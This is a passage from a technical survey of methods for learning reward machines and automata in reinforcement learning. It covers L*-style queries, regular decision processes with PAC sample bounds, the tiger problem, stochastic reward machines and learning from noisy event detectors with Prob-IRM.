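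ISA is guaranteed to need only finitely many new automata, provided that a correct one is within the limits of the search. As in JIRP, this is because there are finitely many candidates and each counterexample permanently rules out at least one. The 2019 experiments allowed only automata without cycles, which can't represent a task such as delivering coffee repeatedly. ISA also can't start until the agent reaches the goal by chance, so it doesn't help the agent reach a difficult goal for the first time. DeepSynth, which a later section describes, learns an automaton from sequences of events without waiting for a reward.

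### Asking for the trace you need

JIRP and ISA work with whatever traces the agent produces. In 1987, Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that chooses its own examples. It learns an automaton by asking a teacher two types of question. In a membership query, it asks whether the automaton should accept a particular sequence. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and asks whether that automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher replies with a counterexample.

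In the coffee task, c stands for getting coffee and o for reaching the office. A sequence is accepted if it includes a delivery. L* first queries the empty sequence, c and o. None is accepted, so it proposes a one-state automaton that accepts nothing. The teacher returns the counterexample "co". Adding o completes a delivery after c but not after the empty sequence, so these two sequences need different states. The sequence "co" needs a third state because it is already accepted. Further queries show that every other sequence behaves like one of these three, and the resulting automaton is correct.

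A reinforcement learner has no teacher to answer its queries, so in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) the agent answers them by acting. For a membership query, it tries to reproduce the sequence and sees whether it gets the reward. For an equivalence query, it checks its stored traces for a counterexample. If it finds none, it keeps learning with the proposed automaton until it encounters one. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same difficulty with membership queries and also gets its counterexamples from ordinary exploration.

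L* needs few queries. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) gives a bound on the number of queries that grows as |I|² + |I|mn², where |I| is the number of possible inputs, m is the length of the longest counterexample and n is the number of states. With 8 inputs, 4 states and a longest counterexample of length 10, the bound is 1,344, up to a constant factor. The paper approximates equivalence queries by testing the proposed machine on a finite number of sequences, so the tests could miss an error.

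The number of attempts per query is a bigger problem. If each step of a sequence goes as intended with probability 0.9, the agent reproduces a 50-step sequence about once in 200 attempts, and a 100-step sequence about once in 38,000. Gaon and Brafman prove that their method converges to an optimal policy if a finite automaton can track how the reward depends on history and the agent keeps trying every action with some minimum probability. The proof relies on the agent repeating each query until it succeeds, but in their implementation the agent gives up after a fixed number of attempts and records the answer as "no", which may be wrong.

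They also tested a version that uses state merging instead of L*. It needs no queries, but an early wrong merge can badly distort the final automaton.

### Help from people, and larger machines

Sometimes a person can answer questions that the agent would need many attempts to answer. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) replaces membership queries with questions about which of two sequences is better. In 2021, Neider and colleagues extended JIRP to let users give advice in the form of finite automata, for example that no sequence without coffee can earn a reward. This leaves the solver fewer machines to consider. The advice may be incomplete or even wrong, since the agent can drop advice that its experience contradicts.

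*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine from an expert's behaviour instead of from rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. A SAT solver searches for machines that satisfy all these constraints. In one experiment with a limit of three states, it found exactly two machines, which were the true one with its states named in two different ways. The method can't separate histories after which the expert acts alike, even if one is more desirable than the other. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) extends the idea to learning the labelling function as well, which a later section covers.

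For larger tasks, the main obstacle is the number of machine states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues (2023) reduced this number with hierarchies in which one machine can call another. Any such hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, but that machine can be exponentially larger. The agent learns the hierarchy from traces, starting with simple tasks and reusing their machines in harder ones. In some experiments, this worked where learning the equivalent single machine was infeasible. However, someone has to provide a suitable series of easier tasks.

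### Which parts work when the state is hidden

ISA can fail to find the memory an agent needs in a POMDP, although the longer ISA paper describes its tasks as POMDPs. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues assume that the current observation and the history of events together contain all relevant information. The cookie domain meets this assumption, but if the task were to eat one cookie, the smallest automaton would have a single transition, on "eaten", and would store nothing about where the cookie might be.

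Requiring a machine to reproduce every reward can also leave no solution. If the events omit something that affects the reward, two episodes can have the same labels but different rewards. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (2022) describes such a case, caused by wrong beliefs about the labels, in which the solver may build ever larger machines in search of one that doesn't exist. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) reports that noisy rewards have a similar effect. A later section covers its remedy, along with Parac and colleagues' extension of ISA to unreliable event detectors.

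The techniques for speeding up learning are separate from the search criterion, so they might still help a method like LRM. For example, JIRP can reuse the value estimates for a state of the old machine if some state of the new machine would give the same rewards for every future sequence of labels. Xu and colleagues prove that two such states have the same optimal values. Reusing values would address a weakness of LRM, whose agent starts from scratch with each new machine. But the proof requires the agent to see the environment state. In the four-state cookie machine, every state gives 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise, so this test would treat all four as interchangeable, even though the agent should go to the button in u₀ and to the green room in u₂. A test for hidden states would also have to compare which labels can come next.

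Shaping transfers more easily because the agent always knows the machine state, even when it can't see the environment state. ISA gives each automaton state a potential that rises as the goal gets closer. In the A-to-D task, the potential is 2 at the start and 3 after A, so reaching A adds a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97. Shaping sped up learning considerably and helped the agent find informative traces earlier. A cookie machine has no accepting state to measure distance to, so a designer would need another potential. The method from *LTL and Beyond* doesn't supply one if it assumes that any label can come next, because eating a cookie would then seem one step away from every machine state. Restricting the method to the labels in LRM's sets N(u, ℓ) would show that the agent has to press the button first.

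Advice can also supply information that the rewards don't. For example, a user could require the cookie machine to change state when the agent presses the button after eating a cookie, and the LRM search could reject any machine that doesn't.

Directed exploration would help with LRM's initial reliance on random actions. The search could direct the agent to enter the blue room after finding the green one empty, rather than wait for this to happen by chance. However, L* tests only whether a sequence earns a reward. To account for hidden states, the agent would have to record which labels can follow the sequence, and repeat the test often enough to see all of them.

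## 2019 to 2024: what can be proved about learning with finite memory

The convergence results so far don't establish how much experience an agent needs when part of its environment is hidden. LRM's theorem applies only as the traces grow without limit, and JIRP's proof assumes that the agent can see the environment state. A separate line of research has produced figures for the experience needed in environments where a finite-state machine can track everything that matters about the past.

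### Regular decision processes

Brafman and De Giacomo introduced these environments in 2019 and called them regular decision processes. In general, the probabilities of the next observation and reward could depend on the history in any way at all. In a regular decision process, they depend on it only through the state of a finite automaton that reads the agent's actions and observations. If qₜ is the automaton's state at step t, then

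Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = θ(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | qₜ, aₜ)

and the next state is qₜ₊₁ = τ(qₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), where τ is a fixed transition rule.

This is close to the definition of a perfect reward machine, and we can turn either one into the other:

- Given a regular decision process, suppose that each label records the action and both observations in full. A reward machine can then copy the automaton's states and transitions, and its state predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does. (It may need one extra state for the start, because it reads its first label only after the first action.)
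- Given a perfect reward machine, treat each pair of an observation and a machine state as one automaton state. These are the pairs that behave like the states of an ordinary MDP, and there are finitely many of them if there are finitely many observations.

Full labels matter only when we start from the regular decision process, because the events a designer chooses may leave out something the automaton must read, such as the button press in the cookie domain.

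Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, describe the cookie domain using an automaton. Each of its states combines the time step, the current observation and one of four values, which correspond to the four states of the perfect machine. After pressing the button, the agent knows the automaton state but not where the cookie is. In the automaton, the cookie's location is undecided, and whichever room the agent enters first has a 50 per cent chance of containing a cookie.

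Restricting the problem to finite automata makes it more manageable. Cipollone and colleagues note that computing a near-optimal policy for a general POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the agent has a full model. Computer scientists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

### The tiger problem

Some simple environments need infinitely many states for exact memory. A standard example is the tiger problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra discussed in 1998. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the other gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85. To keep the calculations short, we assume the episode ends when the agent opens a door and there is no discounting.

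At first, both sides are equally likely. Each report for one side multiplies the odds of that side by 0.85/0.15, and each report for the other side divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on d, the number of reports for one side minus the number for the other:

b(d) = 0.85ᵈ / (0.85ᵈ + 0.15ᵈ)

This gives 0.85 for d = 1, 0.970 for d = 2 and 0.995 for d = 3. As in the four-square corridor, the belief keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it. The next report agrees with the leading side with probability 0.15 + 0.7b(d), which also differs for every d. A perfect machine would have to predict all these probabilities exactly, so it would need infinitely many states.

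A finite machine can approximate this with a capped counter. A cap of three gives seven states, for d from −3 to 3. If the reports keep favouring the same side, the predicted probability of the next report is wrong by less than 0.004. The error is larger when the reports change direction. After five reports for the left and then two for the right, d is 3 and the correct belief is 0.995. The capped counter stops at 3 and then drops to 1, which corresponds to a belief of only 0.85.

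This error need not affect a good policy. The table shows what the agent earns if it listens until d reaches a chosen threshold in either direction and then opens the door that seems safe:

| Threshold | Chance of opening the safe door | Average number of times it listens | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

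The best threshold is three. An agent that follows this policy stops listening once the counter reaches its cap, so the seven-state machine supports an optimal policy even though it isn't perfect. A counter capped at two can't support that policy, because it doesn't distinguish a difference of two from a difference of three. An agent that opened a door at two would earn about 1.2 less per episode. The machine size needed also depends on the rewards. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000 instead of 100, the best threshold would be four.

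Limiting episode length makes the number of histories finite, so the tiger problem becomes a regular decision process. But many of its states are almost identical. When d goes from 5 to 6, the probability that the tiger is on the leading side rises by only 0.00014, and a learner would need a lot of data to detect this.

### Merging histories with similar futures

The learners with guarantees are designed to meet a standard called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Valiant's work on classification. The user chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible.

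These learners estimate what tends to happen after each history and merge histories with similar futures. Cipollone and colleagues' method, RegORL, does this with a fixed set of recorded episodes of length H:

1. It splits the episodes into two halves and uses one half to build an automaton, beginning with a single state.
2. For each time step, it extends every state from the previous step with every action and observation. Each extension is a candidate state, and the method collects all the recorded continuations that follow it.
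3. It accepts the candidate with the most data as a state. If another candidate's continuations differ clearly from those of every accepted state, it accepts that candidate too. Otherwise, it merges the candidate with a similar state and pools their data.
4. In the other half of the data, it replaces each observation with the automaton's state. The result is data from an ordinary MDP, which any suitable offline learning method can use to find a policy.

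In the cookie domain, suppose the agent stands on the same hallway square at the same time step after two different histories. In one, it found the blue room empty, and in the other, it saw the cookie in the green room. The futures are the same, so the histories should merge into one state. If the agent had found the green room empty instead, it would never see a cookie on returning there, so this history needs a separate state.

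Because the comparison uses frequencies, it can also detect the hidden force in the gravity domain, which the LRM objective misses.

The method measures the gap between two candidates as follows. For every possible beginning of a continuation, it computes the share of each candidate's continuations that start that way. The gap is the largest difference between these shares. It counts as real if it is at least

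√(2 log(8(ARO)ᴴ⁻ᵗ/δ) / n)

where n is the smaller number of continuations, A, R and O are the numbers of actions, rewards and observations, and H − t is the number of steps left. With four actions, two rewards, ten observations, five steps left and δ = 0.05, this comes to about √(54/n). Detecting a gap of 0.1 then takes about 5,400 continuations of each candidate, while a gap of 0.01 takes about 540,000.

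Merging matters because most individual histories are too rare to compare. *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid with two rows. In each column, an enemy occupies one of the two cells. Suppose it is in the top cell with probability 0.8 at first, and this probability switches between 0.8 and 0.2 each time the agent hits an enemy. With 50 columns, the automaton needs 100 states, which record the column and the current probability. But any single 50-step history has a probability of at most 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. An earlier method by Abadi and Brafman compared single histories and could need exponentially many episodes. Merged histories all contribute data to the same state.

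### How much data the bounds require

Ronca and De Giacomo's agent collects its own data by choosing actions uniformly at random and ending each episode with a small probability at each step. If it knows an upper limit n on the number of automaton states, the expected number of actions it needs is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

(A·n·Σ / ρη) · [ 1/μ² + n²Σ²A²R² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) ]

Here R is the largest reward rather than the number of rewards. The table gives each quantity's value in the enemy grid with 50 columns:

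| Symbol | Meaning | Enemy grid |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of actions | 2 |
| n | Limit on the number of automaton states | 100 |
| Σ | Number of combinations of action, observation and reward that can occur | 200 |
| R | Largest reward | 1 |
| ρ | Reachability: the lowest probability of reaching any given state within n steps of random play | 0.5 |
| η | Lowest probability of any observation that can occur | 0.2 |
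| μ | Distinguishability: the smallest gap between two states under random play | 0.1 |

The term 1/μ² reflects the data needed to tell states apart. The other term in the brackets reflects the data needed to estimate their probabilities accurately enough to plan. The proof requires errors below (1 − γ)³ε/(3R), and the data needed grows with the inverse square of this bound because halving an error takes four times as much data.

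With γ = 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 in discounted reward. For this small grid, the formula requires about 6 × 10²⁰ actions to guarantee a policy within 1 of the best. The agent would probably need far fewer in practice, but the figure shows that a polynomial bound can be enormous. If the agent doesn't know a limit on the number of states, the bound grows with 1/ε¹⁰ and 1/(1 − γ)³⁰.

Ronca and De Giacomo also show that none of the quantities in their analysis can be left out. For μ, this depends on a common assumption in cryptography, that noisy parity functions are hard to learn. In a noisy parity problem, an agent sees a string of random bits and then one more bit, which usually indicates whether an unknown subset of the string contains an odd number of ones. A small automaton can track whether that number is odd, but it is hard to discover which bits are in the subset.

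Cipollone and colleagues' bound applies to data that someone has already collected. The number of episodes has to be about twice the larger of these two amounts, again ignoring constants and logarithms:

- √H / (d·μ) to learn the automaton;
- H³·n·C / ε² to learn the policy, with one particular offline method.

In these formulas, n is the actual number of automaton states, and μ is measured under the policy that collected the data. The quantity d is the lowest probability, under that policy, of any combination of state, action and observation that can occur at a given step. C, the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between how often the best policy produces such a combination and how often the data-collecting policy does.

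*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* gives a rate of S·A·H³/ε² for an agent that explores a fully observable environment with S states. Once the automaton is known, the rate for learning a policy has a similar form, with C in place of the number of actions, A.

The sample requirement for learning the automaton, which grows as 1/μ, looks too low. RegORL's own test needs about 1/μ² continuations to detect a gap of μ, as does any method that has to tell two nearly fair coins apart. A rate of 1/μ makes sense when an event happens with probability μ after one history and never after another, because the learner should see it within about 1/μ attempts. But for small μ, this rate can't be enough to recover the exact automaton in every case.

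Another version of the method omits states that the data-collecting policy rarely reaches. The omissions reduce the expected reward by at most ε/2, which gives a guarantee for approximate memory. The stated requirement is H^(3/2)·n·A·O·C/(εμ), which does not depend on d.

Cipollone and colleagues also prove a lower bound of H/μ₁ + C·H²/ε² on the amount of data needed. With less data, every algorithm has at least a 1 in 4 chance of failing in some regular decision process. The quantity μ₁ adds up the differences between two states over all continuations of a given length, whereas μ uses only the largest single difference, so μ₁ can be much bigger.

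### Comparing sets of futures

*Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) shows that μ can be as small as about 2⁻ᴴ, which makes RegORL's data requirement exponential in episode length. This can happen in a version of the T-maze where the agent observes one of two patterns, chosen at random, at each corridor step.

Suppose the agent that collected the data always walked to the junction and then turned up half the time. With ten corridor steps left, any particular sequence of observations has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The probability of that sequence followed by an upward turn and a reward is 1 in 2,048 if the goal is up, and zero if it is down. These probabilities differ by only about 0.0005, even though the two situations require opposite turns.

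Deb and colleagues compare sets of continuations instead. For a chosen family 𝒳 of sets, the gap between two distributions p and p′ is the largest value of |p(X) − p′(X)| over all sets X in 𝒳. The set of all continuations in which the agent gets a reward for moving up has probability 0.5 when the goal is up and 0 when the goal is down. If 𝒳 includes this set, the gap is 0.5 however long the corridor is.

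The guarantee holds only if the chosen family of sets distinguishes every pair of states. The set of all continuations with a reward would not distinguish the two situations in this example, because the agent gets a reward half the time in both. A larger family can distinguish more states, but the learner then has more sets to check.

The 2024 version, *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes*, gives a data requirement of about 1/(d·μ), with μ now measured by the new gap. The same doubt about the power of μ applies. The experiments used a simple family of sets, each defined by the presence of one action, reward or observation feature. They compared the method with FlexFringe, a fast state-merging program whose heuristics don't preserve such guarantees. The new method's policies earned an average reward of 0.81 against FlexFringe's 0.69 in a small maze called Cheese, and 0.91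 against 0.33 in Mini-hall. However, the automaton it learned for Mini-hall had 5,134 states, even though episodes lasted only 15 steps.

### Why exploration is the obstacle

All of these methods need data that include the important histories. Suppose an agent has four actions and gets a reward only for performing one particular sequence of ten. An automaton with about a dozen states can describe this task, but random play needs 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average to find the sequence.

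If the agent can't tell from what it sees whether its actions so far are correct, no method can do much better. Trying every sequence once, in any order, would still take about 524,000 attempts on average. But if the agent can see after each action whether it was correct, it can repeat the actions it already knows and try a new one at the next step. It would make 1.5 mistakes per step on average, so even if each mistake ended the attempt, it would succeed on about the 16th attempt.

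Ronca and De Giacomo's agent would still need about a million attempts because it always explores at random. Their bound reflects this through the reachability ρ, which is about one in a million here. The bound is polynomial in 1/ρ, but 1/ρ grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

In the offline setting, the learner uses episodes that another policy has already collected. C would be at most 2 if an expert performed the right sequence in half of those episodes, and about a million if the episodes came from random play. If the data-collecting policy could never complete the sequence, C would be infinite and the guarantee would not apply.

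LRM has the same difficulty. Its 200,000 initial random steps allow 20,000 attempts of ten steps each, so it has about a 2 per cent chance of finding the sequence before it learns its first machine.

### What this means for LRM

None of these data requirements apply to LRM. Deb and colleagues note that it can run on regular decision processes but nobody has proved it sample-efficient. The proofs for the other methods rely on comparing frequencies, while LRM uses only which labels can come next.

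In the tiger problem, both reports remain possible however many times the agent has listened, so with enough data a one-state machine gets the same score as any counter. LRM's objective therefore does not favor the seven-state machine that supports the best policy. Compressing the traces would make this worse by removing the second of two identical reports in a row.

If LRM finds a perfect machine, the theorem about optimal policies applies to it, and ordinary Q-learning with a table over observations and machine states converges to an optimal policy. But the search isn't guaranteed to find a perfect machine, and the convergence result doesn't cover the neural networks in the LRM experiments or the biased updates in QRM.

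Wu and colleagues point out that the methods with guarantees reconstruct a full model of the environment, whereas a reward machine only adds memory to what the agent already observes. Their bounds therefore depend on the number of possible observations, O, because d can be at most 1/(n·A·O). With camera images, d would be so small that the guarantee would be useless, while LRM could still work from a few events if someone supplied detectors for them.

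## 2022 to 2026: unreliable event detectors and noisy rewards

Most of the work described so far assumes that event detectors never make mistakes. Real detectors do, and a mistake can carry over into later steps because each state of a reward machine depends on the one before.

Suppose the detector in the coffee task reports coffee while the agent is on an empty square. The machine moves from u₀ to u₁, so the agent heads for the office. When the agent arrives, the machine moves to its final state, but the agent gets no reward and the episode continues. No later label can undo either move. If the detector gives such a false alarm on 1 per cent of steps, about 40 per cent of 50-step episodes will contain at least one. The four-state cookie machine recovers more easily, because pressing the button leads to u₁ from every state, which corrects any earlier mistake.

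Wrong labels also mislead a learner that has to fit every trace. Suppose the detector misses the coffee in a successful episode, and the agent records { }, { }, {office} and a reward of 1. In another episode it goes to the office without coffee and records { }, {office} and a reward of 0. The two label sequences differ only in the number of empty labels, so the learner adds a machine state to track that number. This state corresponds to nothing in the task, and later episodes will contradict it and lead to more such states.

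Noisy rewards are a simpler problem. If the labels are right and only the size of the reward varies, an agent with the correct machine can always determine which state the machine is in. But a learning algorithm that assumes exact rewards can still go wrong, because it treats every variation as evidence of a missing state.

### Rewards that vary

Corazza and colleagues first presented stochastic reward machines, which handle noisy rewards, in 2022. A stochastic reward machine has the same kind of states and transitions as an ordinary one, but for each machine state and label, it outputs a probability distribution over a bounded range of rewards. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every range contains a single number.

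Their main example is a mining task. The agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to a market without stepping into a trap. The purity of the ore and the market price vary, so the same delivery might earn a reward of 0.95 one time and 1 another.

Corazza and colleagues prove that two stochastic reward machines have the same optimal policies if their expected rewards agree after every sequence of labels. The learner therefore needs the right transitions and average rewards, but not the exact reward distributions.

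Their algorithm, SRMI, extends JIRP's solver-based search for the smallest machine. Instead of demanding the exact rewards in every stored counterexample, SRMI assumes that the agent knows a limit ε on how far a reward can be from its average, and requires

|o(u, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε

for every reward r recorded when label ℓ arrived in machine state u. The solver has to find the expected rewards o(u, ℓ), which are real numbers, along with the true-or-false variables that describe the transitions.

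With ε = 0.1, for example, rewards of 0.95 and 1.08 can come from the same transition if its expected reward is between 0.98 and 1.05. A third reward of 1.2 would require an expected reward of at least 1.1, so the solver would have to assign it to a different transition, perhaps by adding a state.

When a new episode contradicts the machine, SRMI first tries to keep the transitions and adjust only the expected rewards. It searches for a new structure only if that fails. Many values may satisfy the constraints on an expected reward o(u, ℓ), so SRMI then sets it to the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards seen on that transition. For asymmetric noise, a variant instead uses the average of the observed rewards when learning the policy.

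Corazza and colleagues prove that the expected rewards converge to the correct ones and the policy to an optimal one, given sufficiently long episodes and continued exploration. The proof also assumes that noise doesn't hide important differences between rewards. This excludes, for example, a version of the coffee task in which some other reward varies by 0.5 in either direction, so that ε has to be 0.5. A one-state machine that expects 0.5 at every visit to the office would then fit both the successful visits, with a reward of 1, and the unsuccessful ones, with a reward of 0.

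The experiments compared SRMI with JIRP and with a baseline that replays each contradictory episode several times, averages the rewards and passes the averages to JIRP's solver. Each method had ten runs in two environments. In the mining task, SRMI reached an optimal policy sooner than the baseline, which replayed each episode 20 times. JIRP kept searching for larger machines until it ran out of time.

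In the second environment, a farm, the agent has to plant, water, harvest and sell in that order. The condition of the field changes at random, and the average reward depends on its condition at harvest. SRMI again found an optimal policy, while JIRP timed out. The baseline needed only five samples of each episode but got stuck trying to collect them, because the same sequence of field conditions rarely occurs twice. When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise from either environment, all three methods did equally well.

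### A known machine in an unknown state

SRMI still depends on correct labels. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the case where the labels are uncertain but the agent already has the right machine. They treat the problem as a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the environment state and the machine state.

They prove that the choice of detector doesn't change the best possible policy, because a detector computes its output from what the agent has already observed and so adds no information. But a good detector can make the policy much easier to learn by summarising the history as a belief about the machine state.

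Li and colleagues compare three ways of forming this belief:

- Naive takes the detector's best guess at each label and runs the machine on it.
- Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with the detector's probabilities.
- Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) uses a model, such as a recurrent network, that estimates the machine state directly from the whole history.

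If b(u) is the current probability of machine state u and Pr(ℓ) is the detector's probability for label ℓ, the IBU update is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · Pr(ℓ), summed over all pairs (u, ℓ) with δᵤ(u, ℓ) = u′

This treats every reading as fresh evidence, which can be badly wrong. In one of their examples, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Suppose it digs repeatedly in a square that it thinks has a 30 per cent chance of containing gold. Either every dig there yields gold or none does, so more digging shouldn't change the probability that the robot has some. The methods give these probabilities:

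| Digs in the same square | Correct probability | Naive | IBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.83 |

In the experiment, the IBU agent learned to dig repeatedly in the same square. The Naive agent often dug in a nearby square that it believed had a 60 per cent chance of gold, treated the gold as certain and went to the depot with pyrite. The TDM agent dug in several different squares, which, unlike digging repeatedly in one square, raises the chance of having gold.

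IBU has another weakness, which Li and colleagues use to prove that it can be wrong even with an ideal detector. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% probability to having gold and then sees clearly that its load is pyrite. That probability should drop to zero, but IBU can't lower it because the machine has no transition from "has gold" back to "no gold". TDM can correct the mistake because it estimates the machine state afresh from the whole history.

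Li and colleagues also ran tests in three environments with images or other complex sensor data. In Traffic Light, an agent with only a forward-facing camera has to fetch a package and return home, and it gets a delayed penalty for running a red light. Agents using the Naive method often reversed through the junction without seeing the light, because the method couldn't represent the chance that it was red.

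In Kitchen, the agent has to make sure that three chores are done before it leaves a house, and each has a 1 in 3 chance of being done already. IBU agents often stayed in the entrance hall without checking the chores. If the detector gives a 1 in 3 probability at every step that a chore is done, IBU's probability exceeds 98 per cent after ten steps. In the third environment, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour.

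TDM learned about as fast as an agent with the true labels and performed about as well in the end, while recurrent PPO made little progress. The comparison favours TDM, though, because its networks were first trained on 2,000 episodes per environment labelled with the true machine states. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they continued to receive such data while the agent learned to act. Recurrent PPO had to learn what to remember using only rewards.

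TDM's need for the true machine states is also its main practical drawback. Each new machine requires a new model, and there may be few examples of rare transitions. Naive and IBU need only an event detector, which can serve many tasks. In Traffic Light, both worked nearly as well with GPT-4o as with a detector trained for the purpose, although GPT-4o is a general-purpose model from 2024 and had no training examples from that environment.

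### From a sensor reading to a belief

An agent that has neither the machine nor reliable labels has to learn the machine from noisy labels. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for this called Prob-IRM. It extends ISA, which uses logic to learn machines from successful, failed and unfinished episodes. The 2024 version used tabular QRM and had to round its beliefs to a limited set of values. The October 2026 version, by Parać and colleagues, replaced QRM with PPO, whose neural network takes the belief as an input and can handle continuous environments.

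Prob-IRM first works out how far to trust each reading. Two numbers describe a sensor: its sensitivity, the chance that it detects an event that happens, and its specificity, the chance that it stays silent when the event doesn't happen. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor for which both are 99 per cent. Two of the 108 squares in OfficeWorld have coffee machines, so the chance of being at one before taking a reading is 2/108, or about 1.9 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee when the sensor fires is

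(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

If the agent takes 10,800 steps spread evenly over the grid, it spends 200 of them at a coffee machine, and the sensor fires on 198 of those. The sensor also fires by mistake on 106 of the other 10,600 steps. So 198 of the 304 detections, or about 65 per cent, are correct. When the sensor stays silent, the probability that the agent is at a coffee machine is about 0.02 per cent.

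Prob-IRM then updates its belief about the machine state the same way IBU does. If the agent is almost certainly in u₀ when the sensor fires, the belief becomes about 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁. The policy receives these two numbers, along with the agent's position, instead of a single machine state. It could learn to visit the second coffee machine before going to the office, or to risk going straight to the office if the detour is long.

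### Learning from doubtful traces

The logic-based learner, ILASP, still needs definite labels, so Prob-IRM samples them using the sensors' probabilities. It makes ten copies of each recorded episode and, in each copy, randomly labels each event as having happened or not. It then removes empty and repeated labels.

Suppose the agent completes the coffee task after a single coffee reading with a probability of 0.65, and the office detector is perfect. On average, six or seven of the ten copies contain {coffee}, {office} and the rest contain only {office}, but all ten count as examples of success. In other episodes, the agent has gone to the office without coffee and not completed the task, so {office} alone is also an example of not completing it, and no machine can satisfy both kinds of example.

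ISA would have no solution here, but Prob-IRM lets the learner leave examples unexplained at a price. ILASP looks for the machine that minimises

length of the machine's rules + penalties of the examples it doesn't explain

An example's penalty is proportional to its number of copies. If the unsuccessful {office} examples have a larger total penalty than the few misleading successes, the best machine requires coffee and leaves those successes unexplained. An additional state improves the machine only if it reduces the total penalty by more than its rules add in length, which discourages false states.

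Prob-IRM also adjusts the penalties so that successes, failures and unfinished episodes count equally overall. Without this adjustment, the first machine learned for the coffee task captured only the need to avoid decorations, because a randomly moving agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee.

As the agent improves, it increasingly repeats one successful route, so examples of other possibilities become rare and start to look like noise. Prob-IRM therefore generates additional examples from its current machine. It lists every path to success or failure, along with every shorter sequence made by leaving out some of the steps. In the coffee task, the path "coffee, office" also gives "coffee" and "office" as unfinished examples. The generated examples made learning considerably faster in the hardest continuous task. They count a quarter as much as examples from experience,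 and one reason to give them less weight is that they could preserve a mistake in the current machine.

### When to learn a new machine

With noisy labels, one contradictory episode no longer proves the machine is wrong, so Prob-IRM compares the belief at the end of each episode with the outcome. In the example above, the machine gives success a probability of 0.65 when the agent reaches the office, so the error is −log 0.65, or about 0.43. Prob-IRM searches for a new machine when the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.55 for the correct outcome. It adopts the new machine only if ILASP scores it better than the old one, and then restarts the policy.

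Prob-IRM also uses the belief for reward shaping. It gives the machine states potentials like ISA's and averages them, weighted by the belief. Suppose u₀ has a potential of 2 and u₁ a potential of 3. When the coffee sensor fires, the average rises from 2 to 2.65, and the agent gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 2.65 − 2 = 0.62. A more reliable sensor would bring the reward closer to 0.97, which is what the agent would get if the belief moved entirely to u₁.

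Parac and colleagues give failure a very low potential and success a high one, which steers the agent toward success and away from failure. But because the endings have different potentials, their shaping isn't guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

### How well Prob-IRM worked

The 2026 experiments used three tasks in OfficeWorld and three in Water World, where the agent had to touch coloured balls. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, recurrent PPO, and an agent that had a correct handwritten reward machine but the same noisy sensors. In the main tests, noise affected only the sensor for the first required event, or both the coffee and mail sensors when the agent could collect those items in either order.

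| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA with noise | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | Solved | Much worse than without noise | Never succeeded consistently |
| Deliver coffee and mail | Solved | Even worse than on coffee | Failed |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | Solved except at the highest noise level | Failed | Failed |
| Touch red, green and blue in order | Solved | Much worse than without noise | Much slower than Prob-IRM |
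| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | Solved | Much worse than without noise | Slower, but solved it |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan in order | Solved | Failed, even without noise | Failed |

Prob-IRM generally matched the handwritten machine's final performance, though it often took longer because it had to learn a machine first. At the highest noise level in the A-to-D task, one difficult set of maps lowered Prob-IRM's average. ISA failed in the last task because the training system gave it many contradictory examples at once and the solver ran out of time; noise had little to do with it.

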